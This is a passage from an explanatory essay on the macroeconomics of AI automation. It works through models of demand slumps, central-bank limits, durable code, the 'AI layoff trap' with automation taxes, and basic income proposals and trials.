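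People who have all the light they want may still want more of other things. Keynes predicted in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. Flight points out that productivity rose much as Keynes expected, but people used most of the gain to consume more. Future owners of AI might want longer lives, AI companions or large private laboratories, and demand for these has no obvious limit. In Imas's first example, output would stay at 100 if new products led owners to spend 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20.

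How much owners would spend is uncertain. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents a year from each extra dollar of share wealth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates about 1.6 cents for wealth from AI profits, after accounting for who owns shares and how much they spend.

These numbers are per dollar of wealth, while Imas's 20 cents is per dollar of income, so they can't be compared directly. If investors value a company at 20 times its yearly profit, an extra dollar of lasting yearly profit adds $20 to share wealth. At 1.6 cents per dollar of wealth, that raises consumption by 32 cents a year, and at 2.7 cents, by 54. Very rich owners may spend less of each extra dollar than the average shareholder, but this rough calculation suggests that 20 cents is on the low side.

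Falling interest rates could lead firms to borrow and invest the unspent income. The collapse Imas describes can happen only if something stops rates from falling far enough. The central bank therefore matters more than either the Citrini scenario or the island parable suggests.

### A slump or a boom from the same automation

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) build a model in which the central bank largely decides the outcome. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, and wages adjust slowly. The richest tenth of households own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of each extra dollar as they get richer. When AI lets machines do more tasks, the owners' share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent.

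Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. Workers buy their own share of output, so owners must buy the rest, to consume or invest. How much owners buy depends on their income, and at a fixed interest rate, only one level of income leads them to spend just enough to sustain that income. If output was 100 at the start, that level is 40. Owners now receive 43 percent of output, so output falls to 40 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 93.

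In the second case, the central bank does whatever it takes to keep everyone employed. Output then rises by 10 percent over time, a figure Fornaro and Wolf chose as a compromise between pessimistic and optimistic forecasts. The table is based on these assumptions.

| Long-run result | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| AI, fixed real interest rate | 93 | 53 | 40 |
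| AI, full employment | 110 | 63 | 47 |

In the slump, workers get a smaller share of a smaller total, and owners as a group gain nothing from automation. Each firm cuts its own costs, but its layoffs also reduce sales at other firms, and it has no reason to consider that loss. Economists call this effect a demand externality.

In the boom, workers end up slightly better off than before, but their consumption falls before it rises. Their share of income drops at once, while the gain in output depends on years of investment in new machinery.

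The labour share falls by only three percentage points in this example. Flight wrote that a demand shock large enough to outweigh the growth in output would require near-total automation. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, modest automation and a passive central bank are enough to cause a slump, though a much smaller one than in Imas's example.

#### Why the central bank may struggle

Keeping everyone employed can push up inflation at first. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the old wage. Suppose they would hire everyone again if real pay fell by 4 percent. Employers could cut a $25 hourly wage to $24, but they rarely do. Real pay can also fall if prices rise by about 4 percent while the wage stays at $25.

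Many people expect AI to hold prices down. Kevin Warsh, then a likely next chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in early 2026 that it would do so by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf accept that productivity has this effect, but in their simulation the effect is too weak to prevent a burst of inflation in the first years. Inflation is most likely when machines are not much better than the workers they replace. If the central bank insists on stable prices during this period, it has to keep interest rates high and accept unemployment.

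The United States in late 2026 looks a little like this. Prices have risen faster than pay, and employers cut jobs in November after a quarter of rapid growth. But 4 percent unemployment is hardly a slump, and rising energy or import costs could also explain why pay has not kept up with prices.

Some years later, the investment boom ends, and workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption. The central bank has to cut interest rates to keep people employed, but it can't cut them far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. Fornaro and Wolf show the economy getting stuck in this situation, called a liquidity trap, with idle workers and too little investment.

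Their example makes the trap rather easy to fall into because it starts with a safe real interest rate of only 0.5 percent and doesn't allow that rate to drop below zero. With 2 percent inflation, a central bank could lower the real rate to about minus 2 percent by cutting its own rate to zero. But American interest rates were close to zero from the end of 2008 to 2015 and again after the pandemic began, so the limit can matter in practice.

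Economists have worried about a permanent version of this problem since the 1930s and call it secular stagnation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, Gries and Naudé (2018) suggested that weak demand might explain why progress in AI had so far not led to large job losses or to fast growth in productivity and wages.

Cowen considers a liquidity trap unlikely because it requires very poor investment prospects, and rapidly improving AI should create plenty to invest in. Fornaro and Wolf partly agree. Their model covers only automation, and they note that if AI also sped up scientific discovery, the prospect of growth could raise both investment and owners' consumption. They describe their numbers as highly speculative and don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

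#### Paying employers to hire

Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments subsidise wages or cut taxes on labour. Suppose output is 100 and firms pay 57 of it in wages. If the government pays 5 percent of every wage, it adds 3 and workers receive 60. The government raises the 3 by taxing owners. Like a basic income, the subsidy gives workers more to spend, but it also makes them cheaper to employ, which holds prices down.

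The subsidy works best in a slump, when extra spending gives firms a reason to invest. At full employment it can do some harm, because the central bank responds to the extra spending by raising interest rates, which reduces investment.

A wage subsidy also suits mild automation much better than extreme automation. To raise a labour share of 5 percent back to 60, the government would have to pay about 92 percent of every wage. Firms would then hire people for work that machines do better. Fornaro and Wolf's calculation excludes this effect because they assume that the subsidy is too small to change what firms automate. The subsidy also doesn't help people without an employer.

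### When people save too little

In these slumps, people try to save more than firms will invest. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a slower decline caused by too little saving.

People in the model live for two periods of roughly 30 to 40 years each. They work and save in the first, then spend everything in the second. The economy makes two things. Machinery and code produce "corn", which stands for all goods that firms can automate. People produce "prayers", which stand for services that only a person can provide. Some workers can either write code or produce prayers, and they choose whichever pays more.

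Then code becomes durable, and 70 percent of it survives into the next generation, where previously none did. Programmers do well at first, because code that lasts is worth more. But old code piles up, and new programmers have to compete with it, which Kotlikoff describes as competing with dead coders. Once a program can beat every human at chess, for example, nobody needs to pay for a better one to do that job.

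Lower wages then mean less saving. If young workers save a fifth of their wages, a pay cut from $100,000 to $75,000 reduces what they can spend on machinery and other assets from $20,000 to $15,000. Some of that money goes on the rights to old code, which leaves even less for machinery. The old are spending what they own, so the economy ends up with plenty of code and too few machines to run it on.

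Benzell and colleagues simulated this with two different saving rates:

| Change from before the code became durable | Workers save 20% | Workers save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital (machinery) in the long run | about −65% | −35.8% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

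When saving is low, people who are young when the change happens gain the equivalent of 14.2 percent in lifetime welfare, while those born much later lose 16.5 percent. National income falls by far less than wages do, so anyone looking only at growth figures would miss most of the harm. When saving is high, later generations are better off despite slightly lower wages, because they earn more interest.

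In a simplified version of the model, the economy can collapse completely. Corn is the only consumer good, and each unit of code needs a fixed amount of machinery. If code lasts long enough and people save too little, code eventually becomes so plentiful that it is worth nothing. Programmers then earn nothing and save nothing, so the next generation has no machinery and produces nothing. The collapse depends on the fixed proportions. If code could replace machinery completely, new code would keep its value and wages would not fall in this way.

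In an earlier model by some of the same economists, better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when saving is low (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015, *Robots*). In some cases, a small improvement in robots does lasting harm, while a large one makes later generations better off.

One objection is that rich people leave money to their children. Kotlikoff replies that there is little evidence that people care enough about later generations to make up for what those generations would lose to automation. He may be right about most families, but a minority of families own most of the capital, and the largest owners would find it hard to spend their fortunes before they died. If they keep saving, the supply of machinery need not shrink.

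If the owners save almost all their income, though, the economy may run short of customers, whereas it may run short of machines if they spend almost all of it. It is hard to see how both shortages could be severe at once. Imas observes that giving money to people who spend it helps with a shortage of customers, while giving it to people who save helps with a shortage of machines. He favours spreading the ownership of capital partly because it could help with both.

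### What a collapse would take

Flight lists five conditions for a lasting collapse in demand. Firms would have to adopt AI much faster, it would have to replace nearly all workers, computing power would have to grow without limit, new investment would have to absorb very little of the savings, and governments would have to do nothing.

The conditions about technology are less far-fetched than Flight suggests. In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls towards zero, so Imas's labour share of 5 percent is not absurd. But output in that model keeps growing as computing power expands. A tiny labour share makes a collapse possible but is not enough to cause one, because owners can still consume or invest the rest of the income.

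Investment currently accounts for a great deal of spending. Flight puts AI investment in 2026 at about $650 billion, or 2 percent of American output. Econbrowser notes that imports of computers and chips offset much of this in the growth figures, so some of the spending creates jobs and profits abroad. Consumption also grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even as workers' share of income fell.

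Some of that consumption depends on high share prices. The estimate of 2.7 cents per dollar implies that rising share wealth accounted for about half of the growth in consumption in 2025. If investors lost confidence in AI, investment and consumption could fall together. At 2.7 cents per dollar, a $3 trillion drop in share values would reduce consumption by about $80 billion a year, or a quarter of one percent of national income. According to Econbrowser, this alone probably would not make the economy shrink. However, a disorderly crash could also reduce spending by frightening people.

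Interest rates have hit their lower limit before and could do so again. A slump lasting several years therefore seems quite possible, especially if layoffs, falling share prices and mortgage defaults happened at the same time.

For output to halve and stay there, governments would also have to let it happen, which is the hardest condition to believe in a democracy. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, the US government began sending people money within weeks. A government might act too late or do too little, but for output to stay that low, it would have to ignore most of its voters for years. This becomes more likely if voters lose power over their governments.

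Monopoly could reduce output in another way. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) describes an economy in which one firm faces no competition for either customers or workers. Once AI is productive enough, the firm can make more profit by replacing its workers and producing less. An economy with no competition at all is much more extreme than one in which a few companies dominate AI, which may well happen.

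Premise 3 is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it can hold for some years if monetary policy fails and governments act slowly. The lost-customers argument also tends to obscure a less dramatic possibility, that the economy keeps growing while most workers gain very little. In the Citrini debate, the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised a historical example of this, which the historian Robert Allen calls the Engels' pause, after Karl Marx's collaborator. Lichtenberg describes it as a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. Britain still had enough buyers for its economy to keep growing during those decades.

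## Why firms would automate away their own customers

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a firm can gain from replacing workers with AI even when it foresees that layoffs will shrink the market it sells to, because most of the lost sales fall on its competitors. In their model, a tax on automation slows the layoffs, but a basic income does not.

### How many tasks a firm automates

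In a simple example, seven firms sell the same product. Each has 100 tasks and pays a worker $100 a day for each task. AI can do a task for $30 a day, so automating it saves the firm $70. These dollar amounts are scaled up from Falk and Tsoukalas, who set the wage *w* at 1 and the cost of AI *c* at 0.3, so the saving *s* is 0.7.

A displaced worker gets back 30 percent of the lost pay (*η* = 0.3) from a new job or from benefits, and so loses $70 a day. Workers spend half of any income (*λ* = 0.5) on this sector's products. Each automated task therefore costs the sector $35 in sales:

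ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

The seven firms share the sector's sales equally. The firm that laid off the worker loses $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30, which is the demand externality.

Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their business, and the cost rises as they move on to more complex tasks. The constant *k* sets how fast it rises. With *k* = 1, integration costs almost nothing for the first task, $50 for the fiftieth and $100 for the hundredth. Before integration, a firm gains $65 from automating a task, which is $70 minus its own $5 share of the lost sales, so it stops at 65 tasks. If the seven firms maximized their combined profit, they would subtract the whole $35 of lost sales from the $70 and stop at 35 tasks.

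With *N* identical firms, the general formulas are:

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that maximizes joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

gap between them = ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Neither share can fall below zero or rise above 100 percent, and the formula for the gap holds only when both are between those limits. The next table assumes that other buyers spend $100,000 a day in the sector, whatever the firms do.

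| Tasks automated at each firm | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Income of the firm's original workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $19,286 | $9,286 | $10,000 |
| 35 (best for the firms jointly) | $18,061 | $9,898 | $7,550 |
| 65 (what each firm chooses) | $17,011 | $9,448 | $5,450 |
| 100 | $15,786 | $7,786 | $3,000 |

Automating 65 tasks instead of 35 costs each firm $450 a day and its workers $2,100. The firms still earn slightly more than they would without AI, but in this example their owners lose about three-quarters of what they could have gained from automation.

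The joint optimum is best only for the owners, and workers would prefer no automation. A planner who valued a dollar of workers' income even half as much as a dollar of profit would not automate any tasks.

### Why foresight and agreements fail

Suppose all seven firms have each automated 35 tasks and one considers raising its total to 65. It would save $2,100 in labour costs, pay $1,500 for integration and lose $150 of its own sales. It would gain $450, while its rivals together would lose $900. If the rivals had already automated 65 tasks, the firm would start from lower sales, but it would still gain $450 by following them. Automating 65 tasks is therefore the firm's best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy.

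The problem is worse when AI is only a little cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs $80 a task and takes no effort to integrate. Automating all 100 tasks saves a firm $2,000 but costs the sector $3,500 in sales. The table shows how one firm's daily profit changes.

| | The other six keep their workers | The other six automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$3,000 |
| This firm automates | +$1,500 | −$1,500 |

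Automating pays better in both columns, but when every firm does it, each loses $1,500. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so firms can't put much trust in each other's promises to hold back, because every firm gains by breaking its promise.

In the original example, an agreement between four of the seven firms would help somewhat. Its members would count the $20 of lost sales that falls on the group and stop at 50 tasks. All seven would have to join to reach 35, and firms can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI is doing. The threat of retaliation is also weak, because a firm that has already replaced its staff is unlikely to undo the change.

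Bargaining between a firm and its own workers does not address most of the problem. Severance pay makes layoffs more expensive and gives displaced workers money to spend, but rival firms bear six-sevenths of the lost sales and take no part in the negotiation.

A monopolist would stop automating at 35 tasks because it would bear the whole $35. Two competing firms would stop at 52 or 53, and with very many firms the number approaches 70. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that fragmented industries face the greatest danger.

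The monopolist in this example receives half of everything its workers spend, which no real company does. If car workers spend 3 percent of their income on cars, a carmaker without competitors would lose about $2 in sales per automated task and stop at 68. Supermarkets, landlords and other businesses would bear most of the loss. Real monopolies are therefore unlikely to limit automation much. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their one-sector model misses losses in other industries, and argue that it therefore underestimates the problem.

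### Six remedies

Falk and Tsoukalas test retraining, basic income, taxes on profits, profit sharing, private bargaining and a tax on automation. Their formulas give these results for the seven firms:

| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Joint optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Retraining or insurance that replaces 70% of lost pay | 68 | 55 | 13 |
| Basic income | 65 | 35 | 30 |
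| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61 | 35 | 26 |
| Agreement between four firms | 50 (members only) | 35 | 15 |
| $30 tax per automated task | 35 | 35 | 0 |

#### Basic income and payments to displaced workers

Suppose a basic income adds $14,000 a day to the sector's sales, or $2,000 for each firm. Laying off one more worker still saves the firm $70 and costs the sector $35, because the worker receives the basic income with or without the job. The firm's share of that loss is still $5, so it again stops automating at 65 tasks. The extra $2,000 raises profit equally however many tasks the firm automates, so it can't affect which number is best.

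A basic income raises workers' living standards and firms' sales in the model. It might also attract new competitors, which would worsen the externality, but the effect is small here. If the number of firms doubled from 7 to 14, each would automate between 67 and 68 tasks.

Falk and Tsoukalas limit this result to a basic income that is funded from general revenue and leaves wages and spending habits unchanged. If people with a guaranteed income demanded higher wages, firms would have more reason to automate. If they spent less of each extra dollar of pay, a layoff would reduce sales by less.

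Payments to displaced workers differ because people get them only after losing a job. If these payments raise the share of lost pay that workers recover from 30 to 70 percent, a layoff costs the worker $30 and the sector $15, and the gap falls from 30 tasks to 13.

These payments make layoffs less harmful, but firms automate slightly more because each layoff now costs them only about $2 in sales. The gap between the number of tasks they automate and the joint optimum shrinks because the optimum rises from 35 tasks to 55.

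If retraining let displaced workers recover all their lost pay, the externality would disappear, and if it led them to better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think better-paid work is unlikely because workers displaced in past waves had large and lasting drops in earnings.

#### Taxing profits or sharing them

A 25 percent tax on profits turns a $10 gain from automating a task into a gain of $7.50. It also reduces the loss from automating an unprofitable task, but it never turns a gain into a loss, so the firm automates the same tasks it would without the tax.

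Profit sharing changes the choice a little, because workers spend some of the profits in the sector, so each firm's sales depend partly on the other firms' profits. Even if workers received every dollar of profit, each firm would automate 61 tasks. No firm would start sharing profits voluntarily to raise its own sales, because each dollar it gave its workers would bring 50 cents back to the sector but only about 7 cents back to the firm.

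#### A tax on each automated task

A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax charges firms for harm they cause to others. In this example the right rate is $30 per automated task, the amount that rivals lose from each one. The firm then gains $70 − $5 − $30 = $35 per task before integration costs, so it stops automating at 35 tasks. The tax works because it makes each additional task less profitable to automate.

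Whether owners also benefit depends on what the government does with the money. Each firm pays $1,050 a day in tax. If the government returns this as a fixed payment to each firm, profit rises to $9,898. If it keeps the money, profit falls to $8,848, which is less than without the tax. If workers receive the money and spend half of it in the sector, each firm earns about $9,370, still slightly less than without the tax, so owners gain only if they get back more than half of the money.

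The tax office would also have to count automated tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and purchases of AI services, and argue that a rough estimate would still help. This might work for a call centre that replaces its agents, but automated tasks are much harder to count at a new company that never employed anyone to do them. A country that acted alone could drive automation abroad.

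### When AI is cheap and easy to use

The gap between what firms choose and what would be best for them as a group can disappear without any policy, for example if AI becomes easier to integrate while still costing $30 a task.

| Integration cost of the hundredth task | Tasks each firm automates | Joint optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| $65 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| $50 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
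| $35 or less | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At first the gap widens, because firms acting alone automate faster than they would together. It then narrows, because firms acting alone run out of tasks to automate while the joint optimum keeps rising. Once even the hardest task costs no more than $35 to integrate, the firms would automate everything whether they cooperated or competed.

Cheaper AI makes it more likely that firms gain as a group from automation. If AI is free, automating a task saves the full $100 wage and costs the sector $35 in sales, so the firms together gain $65 per task before integration costs. When the costs of AI (*c*) and integration (*k*) are both close to zero, full automation maximizes the firms' combined profit, and each firm would also choose it on its own.

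Firms save more than they lose in sales for almost any values of *λ* and *η*, because a displaced worker's spending can't fall by more than the wage. The only exception is a sector whose workers spend all their pay there and recover none of it after a layoff. The saving then equals the lost sales, so the firms lose nothing by automating together.

In the model, with a wage of $100 and no integration costs, firms face a prisoner's dilemma only if AI costs more than $65 a task. The trap therefore depends on AI being only moderately good. An abstract of the paper, quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, describes "a transitioning economy". The model fits such an economy much better than one in which AI does nearly everything for almost nothing.

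Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless argue that better AI makes the problem worse, because AI may produce more per task than a person, which lets a firm that automates take customers from its rivals. If an automated task yields 20 percent more output, each firm in the example automates about 89 tasks instead of 65. All the firms expand equally, so none gains market share. But better AI widens the gap between the number of tasks firms automate and the joint optimum only while that optimum is below 100 tasks.

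When the gap closes, workers are no better off, because full automation still leaves them with $3,000 instead of $10,000. Owners, however, can no longer raise their profits by collectively restraining automation. A $30 tax would leave automation at 100 percent and only raise revenue.

### Lost sales and lower prices

The model measures incomes and profits in dollars, which overstates the harm when prices fall. Without the productivity advantage, an automated task yields as much output as a human one, so the sector produces the same quantity of goods however many people it lays off. When spending falls, prices drop until everything sells, and the $35 that sellers lose per automated task is money that buyers save on the same goods.

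Suppose AI is free and needs no integration. Automating one task costs the worker $70. The firms save $100 but lose $35 in sales, for a net gain of $65. The worker and the firms' owners together lose $5, but buyers save $35, so society gains $30. If the displaced worker earns $30 in a new job, society's gain equals the value of that work.

Lower prices do not make up for the income that displaced workers lose. When firms go from 35 automated tasks to 65, prices fall by about 6 percent and workers' income falls by 28 percent. But the lower prices do weaken the claim that over-automation is pure waste. That claim is weakest when AI produces more per task, because the planner in the model does not count the extra goods. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates this gain.

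If firms respond to weak sales by cutting production instead of prices, the whole economy produces less, which is the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe. The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* has no central bank, so it can't show whether lower interest rates would replace the missing spending.

### Spending by owners and falling wages

In *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, the AI reviewer Mike (2026) objects that the basic model has only one sector, treats all firms as identical and assumes that owners spend nothing in that sector. Mike claims no expertise in economics, but these objections are reasonable.

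Owners' spending has little effect on how many tasks firms automate. If owners spend 20 cents of each dollar of profit in the sector, as in Imas's example, firms automate 64 tasks instead of 65. If they spend 50 cents, firms automate 61. The joint optimum is 35 in both cases. Owners would close the gap only if they spent almost all their profits in the sector.

This extension still treats the money firms pay for AI as lost to the sector. Some of it pays programmers, builders and power workers, who also buy things, so the true loss of sales is probably smaller.

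Falling wages reduce the gap more. If the daily wage drops by 50 cents for every percentage point of work that firms automate, people become cheaper to keep, and firms stop at 44 tasks, when the wage has fallen to $78. Firms would jointly do best by stopping at 26. Wages could fall far enough to end over-automation, but workers would then earn little more than the cost of the AI that might replace them.

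*The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the erosion of human capabilities to the model to test the assumption that firms are identical. This addition doesn't change the corrective tax when firms are identical, but the total loss is larger if some firms automate more than others.

### Models that reach different conclusions

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) argues that firms may face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It considers local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI. Some keep a team of specialists to work with it. Others replace much of the team with AI, which they pay for by use.

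Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, but has a payroll of $100. An automated firm keeps 70 cents and has no payroll. Workers spend 60 percent of their wages locally, so each firm sells $530 if all of them keep their teams and $470 if all automate. These are one firm's profits:

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
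| This firm keeps its team | $377 | $323 |
| This firm automates | $371 | $329 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. Everyone earns more when all keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money. So firms rebuild if they expect the market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, these expectations make no difference.

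Banerjee and Wang also propose a different policy, in which automated firms would pay firms that keep their teams, much as California makes carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments could end once all the teams were back, whereas Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would have to stay until displaced workers recovered their lost income some other way.

Local ownership may not help much in this model, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms. That assumption fits a town that buys AI from a distant company better than it fits the country where the AI company is based. The trap also depends on specialists adding something that AI lacks. If an automated firm could keep 73 cents of each dollar of sales, it would earn more than a firm with a team even in the larger market, and automation would be the only stable outcome.

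*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a whole economy in which prices, wages and interest rates adjust. In one scenario, where AI makes it harder for people to move into skilled work, automation roughly halves total consumption. The same amount of automation lowers consumption by about 29 percent if AI has no effect on such moves, and by about 7 percent if AI makes them easier. Bayraktar warns against attributing the fall to weak demand alone, because automation in this scenario also makes existing machinery obsolete faster and reduces the work that goes into production.

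In a second scenario, AI is much more productive and consumption rises by 18 percent. A tax high enough to stop automation would prevent that gain. But low-skilled people with little wealth consume about 17 percent less than they would without automation, because they lose pay even though the economy has plenty of customers.

### What the trap would look like

Cost-saving technology normally raises profits, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs. They name customer support, software services and the back offices of banks as places to start.

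This pattern does not appear in national figures for the United States, where the profit share is at a record high. Profits could still be falling in particular industries, and the model's effects might be too small to see while most displaced workers can find other jobs. So far, though, the evidence for the trap is almost entirely theoretical.

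## What a basic income does to spending, work and wellbeing

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income did not slow automation, but it gave workers more money to spend. Whether that money helps firms depends on who pays for the basic income and how much more the firms could produce. It is harder to find out how people would live on a basic income without jobs, because almost everyone who has received such payments in a trial could still look for work.

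### What counts as a basic income

The usual definition of a basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. BIEN's *About basic income* defines it as a regular cash payment to every individual, rather than to households, with no income test or work requirement. The definition doesn't specify an amount, so even $50 a month would qualify if everyone received it. A payment of $3,000 a month to the unemployed would not qualify, because it excludes everyone else.

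Many schemes called basic income do not meet this definition. American pilots usually pay selected residents, most of them poor, for a year or two. Stanford University's *What is Basic Income?* calls such targeted payments guaranteed income. The Canadian province of Ontario ran a "basic income" pilot that offered a single person up to $16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned, and a couple up to $24,027. According to an explainer on an LSE blog, these payments were neither individual nor unconditional. Two people without earnings who moved in together would have lost almost $10,000 a year between them.

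Ontario's scheme worked as a negative income tax, a payment that tops up low incomes and shrinks as earnings rise. If the guarantee is $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $20,000 gets $2,000 and has $22,000 to live on. A basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50 percent tax on earnings also leaves that person with $22,000, because they keep $10,000 of their earnings. The government pays a basic income before checking what the recipient earned, which helps someone who has just lost a job, but it has to collect and pay out far more money.

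Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage, usually for a limited time, and ends when the person finds another job. It generally doesn't cover graduates who haven't found a first job. Under a job guarantee, the government offers work at a set wage to anyone who wants it, which gives people something to do as well as money.

Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI and robots, wants a "universal high income". In an April 2026 post reported by The Washington Times (2026), he called federal checks "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". According to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*, the idea is that robots will make goods so cheap that everyone can afford to live well. In his post, Musk did not specify an amount or a tax to pay for it.

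### Who proposes it as an answer to AI

*Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for taxes on AI companies to fund a basic income. The passage quoted in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) is more conditional than that headline. Amodei writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, governments will probably have to provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force", which would not be universal. He describes basic income as one way to provide that support.

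Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives priority to expanded unemployment insurance in its "10% scenario". It mentions basic income only as a possibility if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who helped fund one of the largest American basic income trials, said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. He now favours giving people a stake in AI.

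Knight writes that AI leaders want a basic income to keep up demand and political stability. But in the passages Knight quotes, Amodei, Musk and Altman don't mention customers. Only Robert Reich, who doesn't run an AI company, makes the argument about lost customers.

Some politicians have also become more open to the idea. The British minister Jason Stockwood called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, according to Rogelberg's *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI. By October, he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He also wanted to tax AI revenue, though to pay for retraining and rebuilding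 the labour market.

At a government summit in November, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz about a basic income. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that Merz saw many drawbacks but expected AI to change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such matters in the coming years. He was far from proposing a basic income, but his answer was more open than his party's usual rejection. The forecasts behind the German debate are also fairly mild. According to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026), the head of the Federal Employment Agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps create as many.

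### How the payment changes spending

A basic income funded by taxes takes money from some people and gives it to others, so it raises spending only if the people who gain spend more of each extra dollar than the people who lose:

extra spending = net transfer × (recipients' propensity to consume − taxpayers' propensity to consume)

Take a town of ten people who each receive $1,000 a month. The two richest pay for it with a tax of $5,000 each, but they also receive $1,000 each, so the net transfer is $8,000. The other eight people spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, which adds $7,200 to the town's spending. The table shows how much of this the taxpayers offset by spending less.

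| What the two taxpayers spend of an extra dollar | Recipients' spending | Taxpayers' spending | Town's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | +$7,200 | −$1,600 | +$5,600 |
| 54 cents | +$7,200 | −$4,320 | +$2,880 |
| 90 cents | +$7,200 | −$7,200 | $0 |

The top row uses Imas's assumption about owners. The 54 cents is the higher of the two rough figures calculated earlier for shareholders with a lasting rise in profits. The bottom row resembles a basic income funded by a tax on ordinary wages, which moves money between similar people. If the government borrowed the money, spending could rise by more than in any of these rows, at least until somebody had to repay the debt.

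The same calculation shows how large a payment the worst scenarios would need. In Imas's example without investment, output fell from 100 to about 52. Moving 10 from owners to workers raises the first round of spending by 7, and later rounds bring output to about 61. Returning output to 100 would take a transfer of about 52, more than half of that restored output.

#### More goods or higher prices

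Extra spending leads to extra goods only if firms have workers, machines and materials to spare. Suppose the town's firms sold $50,000 of goods a month before the basic income, and spending then rises by $5,600, as in the top row. This table excludes later rounds of spending.

| What firms could produce, at the old prices | Output | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | up 11% | unchanged |
| $53,000 | up 6% | up about 5% |
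| $50,000 | unchanged | up about 11% |

Even in the last row, higher prices don't cancel the payment. If the eight recipients used to buy $30,000 of the $50,000, they now spend $37,200 out of $55,600, so their share of the goods rises from 60 to 67 percent and the two taxpayers get less. At full capacity, a basic income therefore changes who gets the goods but not the total quantity sold. It restores lost sales only where premise 3 holds and firms are idle because they lack customers.

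Musk expects no inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the government increased the supply of money. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist replies that this is possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

But AI won't increase the supply of everything equally. Suppose people spend 30 percent of their money on housing and 70 percent on other things. Government checks double total spending, and robots triple the supply of everything except housing. If people divide their money as before, rents double and other prices fall by a third. Average prices rise by only about 7 percent, so the prediction looks nearly right, but a tenant whose income hadn't doubled might not be able to pay the rent.

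### Cash in Kenyan villages

In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied an experiment in western Kenya, where the economy had capacity to spare. The charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. A household qualified if its home had a thatched roof, as about a third did. The money came by phone in three instalments over eight months and equalled about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year.

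Egger and colleagues randomly chose which of the experiment's 653 villages received cash. They also randomized how much cash reached each area, giving transfers to two-thirds of the villages in some groups and one-third in others. This let them compare places surrounded by a lot of new money with places surrounded by less, and see how far the spending spread.

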